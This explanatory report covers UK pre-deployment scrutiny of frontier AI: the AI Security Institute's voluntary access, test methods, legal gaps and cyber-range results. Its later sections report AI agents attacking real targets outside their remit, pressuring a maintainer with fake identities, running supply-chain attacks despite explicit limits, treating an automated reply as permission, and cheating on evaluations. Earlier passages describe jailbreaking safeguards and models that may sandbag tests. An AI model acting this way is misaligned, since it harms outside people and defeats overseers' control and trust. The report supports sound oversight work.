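# How UK authorities scrutinise frontier AI models before release

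## What is pre-deployment scrutiny, and which UK bodies take part?

Pre-deployment scrutiny is the examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) model by people outside the company that built it, before the company releases it to users. In the United Kingdom, most of this scrutiny is voluntary for developers. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests many of the most capable models before launch with their developers' permission, but no UK law requires developers to allow this. Regulators with legal powers, such as the Financial Conduct Authority and Ofcom, mostly examine AI after a bank or website has started using it.

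An AI model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. It is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which the developer adjusts during training until the program produces useful text, code or images. For the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023, the British government defined frontier AI as models that handle many kinds of task at least as well as the most advanced models of the day. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology repeated this definition in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). The standard rises as models improve. A model at the frontier in 2023 is now far behind it, so anyone monitoring the frontier needs continued access to new models.

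Firms based in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). British officials are therefore usually asking a foreign company about a product that is not yet on sale in Britain. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, because many of the staff behind Google's Gemini models work in London.

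### From training to general release

Training a model can take months, during which an outsider could in principle examine the training data, the developer's safety plans or unfinished versions of the model. Few British bodies have any legal reason to look this early. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, is an exception. Its executive director, William Malcolm, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights at a hearing, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), that the ICO's remit covers any processing of personal data, from model training to smartphone apps.

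Once the model works well enough, the developer's own staff start to use it, for instance to write code or run experiments. This is internal deployment. The public cannot try the model yet, and may not know that it exists, but it is already doing real work on real computers. Nor does harm have to wait for a launch. In the summer of 2026 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that versions of its Claude models had breached three companies' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and its rival OpenAI disclosed unexpected autonomous behaviour by an experimental agent during an internal evaluation, as IBTimes UK reported in *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as browsing the web or running programs.)

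Outside testing can do the most good once a model works but before it launches, because the developer can still change the model or its safeguards (the measures that stop it from helping with harmful requests).

Some developers then make a limited release, giving the model to selected customers or researchers but not to the public. This makes "before release" ambiguous, since several companies may already be using a model that the public can't. The best-known model to be held back is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in the world's computer networks. According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. AISI published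 its findings six days after the announcement.

Once a model is on general release, anyone can examine it, including regulators. How much can be done about a problem they find depends on the form of the release. If the developer runs the model on its own computers and users reach it over the internet, the developer can add safeguards later or withdraw it. If the developer publishes the parameters, which makes it an open-weight model, anyone can copy and alter it, and nobody can recall it even if an outsider finds a serious problem the next day.

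### Being told, testing, judging and stopping

"Scrutiny" can mean four quite different things, and an authority can have one of them without the others.

In the least demanding form of scrutiny, the authority is told that a model exists and what its developer believes it can do. A telephone call is enough. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, an announcement from 10 Downing Street, reports that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November 2026 and pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research. What he learned from them depended on what they chose to tell him.

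Testing means the authority's own staff run the model. A New York Times reporter watched four AISI experts try to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first. The experts then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions, and eventually it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. This kind of test shows what a determined person can get from a model, but it doesn't settle whether the company should release the model anyway, perhaps with better filters.

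Deciding whether a model is safe to release requires a threshold for how much help with a weapon, or how much skill at hacking, is too much. Developers currently set these thresholds themselves. They assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence also showed that they use different thresholds and decide for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A model that fails at one company might therefore pass at another. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took the view that the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

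No UK body has the legal power to stop a release, meaning to delay or forbid it, on general safety grounds. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, asked the regulators present whether any of them could give or refuse prior approval for a new AI product. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), said the EHRC could not. Malcolm said that organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but that the ICO had "no veto as such". In its September report, announced under the title *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee concluded more broadly that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to prevent the release of those that pose unacceptable risks.

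By contrast, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency must license a medicine before a company may market it in the UK. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, resisted this comparison in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, saying that AI is "much more similar to, say, the internet" (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

In the case of Mythos, the four were divided between AISI and Anthropic. AISI knew about the model and tested it, while Anthropic judged that the public should not have it and held it back. If Anthropic had decided to release it, AISI's findings would have had no legal force to prevent the release.

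### Regulating uses rather than models

UK authorities have no power to stop a model because of a choice the government made in March 2023. In a White paper, a formal statement of policy, it left AI to existing regulators instead of creating an AI regulator. It gave them five principles to interpret within their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. A new central team in government would keep the regulators' work consistent and look for gaps between them.

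Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to handle loan applications. The Financial Conduct Authority can ask whether the bank treats its customers fairly, the ICO can ask what happens to their personal data, and the EHRC can ask whether the system discriminates. All three start from the bank's conduct, and none is responsible for finding out whether the underlying model would also help someone break into a hospital's computers.

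One reasonable argument for the arrangement is that a regulator that knows lending or broadcasting is well placed to recognise harm there, whatever software caused it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also argued in 2024 that writing rules before anyone properly understood the risks would deprive the country of some of the benefits and leave it slow to adapt. Andrew Breeze, a director at Ofcom, described the underlying disagreement to the Joint Committee on Human Rights as a choice between two analogies. If AI resembles electricity, the state can leave it to the regulators of the sectors where its effects are most acute, but if it is closer to pharmaceuticals, it may need something more specific.

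In February 2024 the same department conceded that highly capable general-purpose models fit the scheme badly. It set out a case for binding requirements on the small number of companies that build them, and promised to legislate once it was confident that legislation was right. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

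In the meantime ministers have dealt with gaps one harm at a time. In February 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, the MP who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, asked Narayan whether anyone had completed an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he had not seen a single one covering the whole field. His example of a gap that had been found and acted on was AI chatbots, some of which could fall outside the Online Safety Act 2023 because they neither connect users with one another nor search the live web. By the end of April Parliament had given ministers a power to amend the Act to deal with AI chatbots, as LBC reported in *Darren Jones says Westminster must get better at governing* (2026). This approach works for harms that people have already suffered and complained about, but it is much less suited to a capability that first appears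 in an unreleased model.

Narayan saw AISI as the way to address that weakness. Regulators would mostly check compliance after release, while the institute would study models and help developers reduce risks beforehand.

### The bodies and what they do

**The AI Security Institute** began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the government later renamed it to stress national security. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that it had about 100 staff, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million of public money. It tests models and carries out research but has no regulatory powers. Narayan told Reuters in the summer that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. That access depends on the companies' goodwill. In September the Financial Times reported that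 Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. In the same article, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, the central department that supports the Prime Minister. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until Burnham took office in July 2026 and divided that department's functions among others. The Cabinet Office announced the transfer in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), and the AI Security Institute's page on the government website confirms it. At the end of November, the institute's own website still named the former department at the foot of the page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Online safety policy,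 which covers what chatbots may do to their users, went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, so it is no longer in the same department as the institute, as it was in February.

**The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)** is the UK's technical authority on cyber security and part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. It advises organisations and helps them through attacks, but it is not a regulator. In *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Dan Jarvis (2026) said the NCSC had handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, over twice as many as the year before. The NCSC has a clear interest in frontier models, as it has told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure within two years, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

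**The Bank of England**, the central bank, looks after the stability of the financial system as a whole. Its **Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)** supervises banks, insurers and the largest investment firms, and checks that they can survive losses and disruption. More than 75% of UK financial firms use AI, according to evidence to Parliament's Treasury Committee reported in CoinGeek's *UK's AI approach in finance risks harm to consumers and systems*. A flaw in one widely used model could therefore affect many firms at once.

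**The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)** regulates how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets. It can question a bank about the AI it uses, but the company that built the model is normally outside the FCA's regulatory perimeter (the firms and activities it may legally supervise).

**The Treasury**, the UK's finance ministry, decides which outside suppliers count as "critical third parties". Financial regulators then oversee the services those suppliers provide to the financial sector. The Treasury itself supervises no firms. CoinGeek reported that it had designated no critical third parties by January 2026.

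**The Information Commissioner's Office** covers the whole economy, because almost every organisation handles personal data. Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the office prefers to work with developers while they are still designing a product, and that it has the legal powers to intervene when things go wrong.

**Ofcom** regulates communications, including post, broadcasting and online safety. Breeze told the same hearing that Ofcom's powers over AI apply to deployment and particular uses, within the sectors Parliament has given it. It employs around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, so the law limits its role more than a lack of expertise does.

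**The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA)** protects competition and consumers. It has reviewed the market for foundation models, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models. It might examine whether a few companies control that market, or whether one of them misleads its customers. It is not responsible for assessing whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

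These are some of the UK regulators whose remits touch AI. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) counts at least 13. The table shows what each body described here can see before a developer releases a model. "Statute" means a power under an Act of Parliament. None of the statutory powers in the table allows a body to approve or refuse a model on general safety grounds.

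| Body | What it can see before release | By what right |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models that developers choose to share, which it tests itself | Agreement |
| NCSC | Whatever AISI, the rest of government or the companies share with it | Agreement; no power to demand a model |
| Bank of England and PRA | Supervised firms' plans for using a model | Statute over those firms; none over a developer, unless the Treasury designates it |
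| FCA | Regulated firms' plans for using a model, especially with customers | Statute over those firms; none over a developer, unless the Treasury designates it |
| Treasury | No model; it chooses which suppliers to designate | Statute to designate; none to examine a model |
| ICO | How a developer uses personal data, including in training | Statute, limited to personal data |
| Ofcom | Information about the online services it regulates, including their AI features | Statute over those services; none over models as such |
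| CMA | Information that bears on competition or consumer protection | Statute, limited to those purposes |

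## How does the AI Security Institute get to test a model before release?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests an unreleased model when the developer agrees to give it access. These agreements are backed by two sets of international commitments, from 2023 and 2024, and three memoranda that the British government signed with American companies in 2025. A company could ignore all of them without breaking UK law, though official accounts have sometimes made the promises sound firmer than they are.

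### What the developers promised

The first promises date from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On its second day, 2 November 2023, leaders of ten countries and the European Union discussed testing with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They agreed that models should be tested for harmful capabilities both before and after deployment. No company promised to give a model to any particular government, and the statement does not set a notice period or define access.

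The statement also favours the country where a model is made, because governments accepted an "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations happen for models "developed within their countries". For ChatGPT or Claude, that would probably be the US government. Britain's claim to a role rests on a reservation that follows, under which governments remain responsible for protecting their citizens from models deployed in their countries, and on a plan for governments to share results with one another.

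Officials soon summarised this in stronger terms. In a progress report, the AI Safety Institute (AISI's name at the time) wrote that the companies at Bletchley had agreed to let governments test their models before release. A UK government press release stayed closer to the text, saying that governments had "a role in seeing that external safety testing of frontier AI models occurs", which a company can accept without promising to submit its next model.

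Six months later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen organisations agreed to more detailed voluntary commitments. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory would publish a safety framework, assess a model's risks before deploying it, and set thresholds beyond which the risk would be intolerable. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. This is the strongest promise in any of the documents, but the company sets the thresholds and decides whether the model has crossed them.

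The Seoul text is looser on outside testing. Companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators, their home governments, or other bodies those governments consider suitable. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, and none of the sixteen signatories is headquartered in Britain. (Google, which is based in California, signed for the group that includes London-based Google DeepMind.) AISI therefore has no special standing under the commitments. It can take part as an independent evaluator, or because the American government considers it suitable. The signatories also promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company that involves no outsiders can keep that promise by saying so.

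The agreements with individual companies date from 2025 and deal mainly with economic growth and public services. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in February, the company and AISI "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum does not mention unreleased models. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, is more tentative. Cooperation on security "may include" a larger partnership with AISI and a new programme for sharing technical information. OpenAI described the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

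Only Google DeepMind put access to models in writing. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025), the company is to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum lasts 36 months, so it should run until late 2028. It doesn't define "priority" or "technical access", or specify that access will come before release. A separate research agreement, which AISI announced in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, covers shared data and joint publications. One of its first subjects is how to monitor a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

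All three memoranda with the government are voluntary and not legally binding. The testing predates them, since AISI was already working on models from all three companies in 2024. In a letter of September 2026, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI referred to its "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers". AISI and each company have to settle the practical matters that the published documents leave open through those arrangements and whatever they agree for each launch.

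### One test, from notice to publication

Testing begins when the developer tells AISI that a model is coming. None of the commitments or memoranda sets how early this must happen. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published just before Bletchley, suggested that a developer inform the relevant authorities when a model reached one of its risk thresholds, and again before deployment, once the developer had added protections and assessed the remaining risk. This was one of many possible practices in the document, none of them compulsory.

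AISI then decides whether to test the model. In 2024 it said that it lacked the capacity to test every release (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It chose models by their estimated risk, using rough guides such as the computing power used in training and how widely the developer planned to release the model. By October 2024 it was concentrating on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. AISI conceded in its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that this could miss other systems that pose a risk.

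Next the developer chooses which version of the model to supply. An early version leaves more time to fix problems, but the developer may keep training it, in which case AISI's findings describe a model the developer never releases. A late version is closer to the final product but leaves less time for changes. AISI has argued that a better system would test at several points: when a model in training overtakes the previous best, after major updates, when the developer adds tools such as web search, and when outsiders discover new ways around safeguards.

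The time allowed largely determines how deep the test can go. In October 2024 AISI described a three-tier pilot scheme in which a worrying or surprising result at one tier triggers the next.

| Tier | What the testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Light | Run automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report |
| 2. Standard | Adapt their methods to the model, devise new attacks, read some answers closely and bring in some outside expertise | One to two weeks |
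| 3. Elevated | Carry out full expert testing, sometimes with trials on human participants | Several weeks |

A model that needed all three tiers would take a month or more to test. If the launch is ten days away, AISI may finish only the first tier, which it describes as low in accuracy. AISI also did not know how often the quick tests miss something that a slower test would catch, and a miss at the first tier means that nobody runs the slower test. It called the tiers a work in progress, so the current timings may differ, but it named tight deadlines before deployment as a key challenge.

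The evaluations fall into four broad kinds. In automated tests, the model answers large sets of questions, often open-ended, and another AI model marks the answers against criteria written by experts. AISI calibrates this automatic marker against scores from human experts. In agent tests, the model gets tools and a task with many steps. A common format is "capture the flag", where the model must break into a practice computer system and find hidden text. Success is easy to score because the model either finds the text or doesn't.

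In red-teaming, human specialists test the model by hand. They may work through the steps of a particular crime to see where the model helps, or give it a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far it gets. This takes so much expert time that testers usually try each scenario only once. Human uplift studies, which take even longer, compare people who use the model for a task with people who use existing tools such as internet search. Of the four, this comes closest to measuring whether a model would make an attack easier, because a correct answer about microbiology helps an attacker little if they could have looked it up.

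AISI applies these methods to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that act without supervision, and the strength of safeguards. In early 2024 it was also testing whether a chatbot gave teenagers different career advice depending on how wealthy their parents were. A year later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the institute's present name and a new team on criminal misuse, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, nevertheless said the institute's work would not change.

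After the tests, AISI reports back to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told the New York Times in an article carried by The Indian Express that developers then "try to fix it, report something back to us". In its 2024 account, AISI gave no guarantee that its feedback was accurate, disclaimed responsibility for release decisions, and said it does not aim to declare any system "safe". AISI therefore does not approve models at any point in the process. The developer may fix a problem, fix part of it, or launch on schedule regardless. If the developer makes a fix, AISI needs to test again to find out whether it works, which takes up more of the remaining time.

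Publication comes last and often covers only part of the work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) aims to release selected results, but withholds commercial secrets and anything sensitive for national security. It also keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. Its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026. The published material can be unflattering to a developer or to AISI itself. In autumn 2026, AISI's website carried an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of AISI's own cyber tests.

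The developer publishes its own account of the model, but under the Seoul commitments it may leave out information that would increase risk or is too commercially sensitive to justify disclosure. When neither AISI nor the developer publishes anything, the public can't tell whether AISI found no problem, found one it had to keep secret, or never received the model.

### How much of the model can the testers see?

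Specialists sort access into three levels, black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they don't always define them the same way. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, urged developers, evaluators and policymakers to adopt shared definitions. The descriptions below follow common usage.

With **black-box access**, testers send the model questions and read its answers, much as a customer would. If they obtain a working recipe for a poison, they have shown that the model can produce one. They learn much less if they fail, because the model may be unable to produce one, a filter may have blocked the answer, or they may have asked in the wrong way.

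**Grey-box access** also gives testers a partial view of the system's inner workings, or some control over them. The developer might switch off the filters, show the model's full written reasoning, or let the testers train the model further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. This helps testers tell those explanations apart. If the model still can't give the recipe with its filters off and after extra training in chemistry, it becomes more plausible that the model lacks the ability.

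**White-box access** means that testers can examine the model's parameters and the calculations it makes as it runs. They can alter the model directly, for example to suppress its refusals, and look for internal signs that it has recognised a test and is deliberately underperforming. AISI raised a related worry in 2024, that someone might manipulate a future system into failing particular tests. White-box access gives testers the best chance of catching this, but no proof, because researchers can still interpret only a small part of what happens inside a large model.

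AISI's published methods include fine-tuning a model and building extra software around it, so its testers can sometimes do more than an ordinary customer. However, none of the commitments or memoranda guarantees them a particular level of access, and Google DeepMind's "priority technical access" could mean any of the three levels.

Developers have a legitimate reason for caution, because anyone with deep access to a model could be a route for stealing or tampering with it. RUSI proposes giving testers only the access they need, for a limited time and under agreed security controls, without letting security concerns block tests that matter for safety. On 1 October 2026, AISI published an update on security changes to its own evaluations and acknowledged that more remained to be done.

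### Testing with the safeguards switched off

Suppose a chatbot refuses to help someone attack a power station's computers. Testing it with the safeguards switched off would show whether the underlying model is able to help. This matters if a thief copies the model, the developer later publishes its parameters, or staff inside the company use a version without the public filters. Testing the finished product would show whether a member of the public can get that help, and how much effort it takes. Davies's team, for example, needed about six hours to get hacking tips from a new version of ChatGPT. That figure measures the strength of the safeguards, and is only weak evidence of how well the model can hack.

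Results from tests with and without safeguards are easy to confuse. A model that performs alarmingly without safeguards may be hard to misuse in practice if its safeguards are strong. But even when a product refuses every dangerous request, the underlying model may still have a dangerous ability that people can use once somebody finds a way past the filter.

AISI tests a model's safeguards and also breaks them to measure the abilities underneath. How well it can measure those abilities depends heavily on what the developer supplies. If AISI receives only the protected product, its testers must spend part of a short test getting past the filters, and may then see less than the model can do. AISI said in 2024 that even under better conditions it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to extract as much from a model as a determined attacker might.

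### Money, staff and legal status

AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, according to Mint. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, puts the budget at almost $90 million, about the same amount. The larger totals sometimes reported, including the £240 million the institute received from the government in 2025 and the New York Times's figure of £360 million, must cover several years, given the annual budget of £66 million. The equivalent American agency has $10 million a year according to Mint and $15 million according to Delo.

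The institute has grown quickly from the two dozen researchers it reported in February 2024. Some of its staff came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join. It competes for staff with the companies whose models it tests. The Commons business committee concluded that the institute's work depends on its ability to attract talent and on voluntary cooperation from developers, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

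According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights noted that AISI is part of a government department and has no statutory power. The institute can't demand a model, fine a company or delay a launch. It has called itself "a secondary check", behind whatever checks the developer does. In October 2025, the government was asked whether it planned to give AISI binding regulatory functions. In a written answer headed "AI Security Institute", it restated its policy of leaving most AI systems to existing regulators.

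### How well does voluntary access work?

In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to provide pre-release testing had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). AISI had already announced that pre-deployment testing was under way, which could be true even if only one company had cooperated. Computer Weekly asked the government whether voluntary commitments were enough, given these problems. The department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

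Access improved within months. By November 2024 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with AISI to test their most advanced models, and AISI counted 16 models evaluated in its first year. It also tests models that are already public, so the number of pre-release tests was probably lower. That month AISI and its American counterpart published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By 2026 early access was so normal that it made the news in September when Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Britain had kept its pre-release access to the most powerful models and that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

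Supporters of the voluntary system can fairly point out that it gives the British government access to models that almost no other government sees. Narayan called this position "really, really unique" in an interview described in ITPro's *Reports*. The system was also quick to set up, because AISI did not have to wait for Parliament to define a frontier model, and AISI can change its tests whenever the models change.

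Trust also matters, since a company may talk more openly about a weakness to researchers who will help fix it than to officials who might punish the company. Davies's account of developers working with his team to strengthen their systems is consistent with this. But it doesn't show that the trust would disappear if AISI had legal powers, since the Information Commissioner's Office has them and still prefers to work with developers early.

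This arrangement is weak because the developer controls every stage and decides when to release the model, whatever the test finds. It can refuse a test. It can also agree to one but supply the model only a few days before launch, or provide only the version with safeguards, and still truthfully say that AISI tested it. This is more likely with the models that matter most, because a company racing a rival to launch has the least time for testing. The developer's own government may also intervene, as the dispute over Mythos 5.1 showed.

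The access that Narayan announced in October rests on the same basis as before. He combined it with a package of measures on AI threats. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

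## What has the Institute's testing found, and what has it changed?

In AISI's tests during 2026, AI models progressed from sometimes completing a simulated attack on a poorly defended company network to completing one on a well-defended network in every uninterrupted attempt. By the end of 2025, AISI had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described repairing safeguards after AISI's work. The public record doesn't show a developer delaying or limiting a release because of AISI's findings.

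### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI measures models' hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, practice networks that it builds to resemble an organisation's computers. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had solved any task at that level before April 2025.

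AISI concluded from this result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks once someone had given it access. AISI had told the model to attack and let it into the network, which had no defenders and little defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would handle the equipment itself.

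A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

The change of version matters to anyone relying on a pre-release test, because AISI's first published result probably described a weaker model than the one that the selected organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme were using. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that Mythos Preview had an early internal version and a much stronger April version, and that Anthropic gave those organisations the April version.

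### What do 3 successes in 10 attempts establish?

Suppose every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, p, and no attempt affects another. The chance of exactly k successes in 10 attempts is then C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed.

A 95% confidence interval contains the values of p that fit the observed result reasonably well. Here it runs from 6.7%, at which 3 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, to about 65%, at which 3 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. So after 10 attempts, the model's true success rate on this range could plausibly be anything from 1 in 15 to nearly 2 in 3.

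This is too wide for most comparisons. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the older one, but a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time if the two were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts. GPT-5.5 and the older Mythos Preview had identical scores but could still differ considerably. Opus 4.6 never finished in 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%. The average number of steps is better evidence of a gap between models because it uses the partial progress in every attempt.

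The three successes show that the model can finish the range, though one would have been enough. This matters because an attacker can try again. Even if the true success rate is at the bottom of the interval, ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success. However, a real company might notice a failed attempt and close the gap before the next one.

The interval also covers only random variation within AISI's own set-up, not how closely the range resembles a hospital's network. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit, so a better-funded attacker might do better. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating behaviour in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some apparent successes may be less impressive than they look.

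### A harder network

AISI responded by spending five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network has much stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not build in a route through it.

On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved the simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, with a twelfth lost to an infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The same calculation as before gives an interval of about 74% to 100% for 12 successes in 12 runs, so luck is a poor explanation for this result. Help Net Security's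 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI made the task easier by mistake when it misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details. The range also had no security team to respond to alerts, some Windows protections were off, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Zero Energy also doesn't include the cloud services that most organisations rely on. Peter Haigh of the NCSC pointed out in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones. Haigh also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation today.

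### Attacks outside the test

Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a requested attack. In July 2026, AISI found that some models had gone on to attack targets they had not been given.

While comparing an existing range with a new one, AISI ran seven models 122 times with live internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

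Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%) involved such actions. These figures are poor estimates of how often the behaviour would happen elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reported that its model had reused a login token left by another company's agent. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity.

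Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two criticisms. Some critics argued that AISI should never have allowed the models onto the open internet, and others doubted that the behaviour was "rogue", since the task was to hack. AISI largely accepted the first criticism. It admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation. The second criticism also has some merit, because AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and mistakes in its prompts made the task look impossible by legitimate means in a number of runs. But the prompt named the networks the agents could attack, and some agents went outside them even when they had the instructions they needed to succeed.

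AISI then studied the behaviour in a simulated internet, where no real person could be affected. It tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, and published the results on 28 September. Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software the target relies on) in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The article doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval from it. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

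The test's main weakness is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result. Astra often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated the reply as approval.

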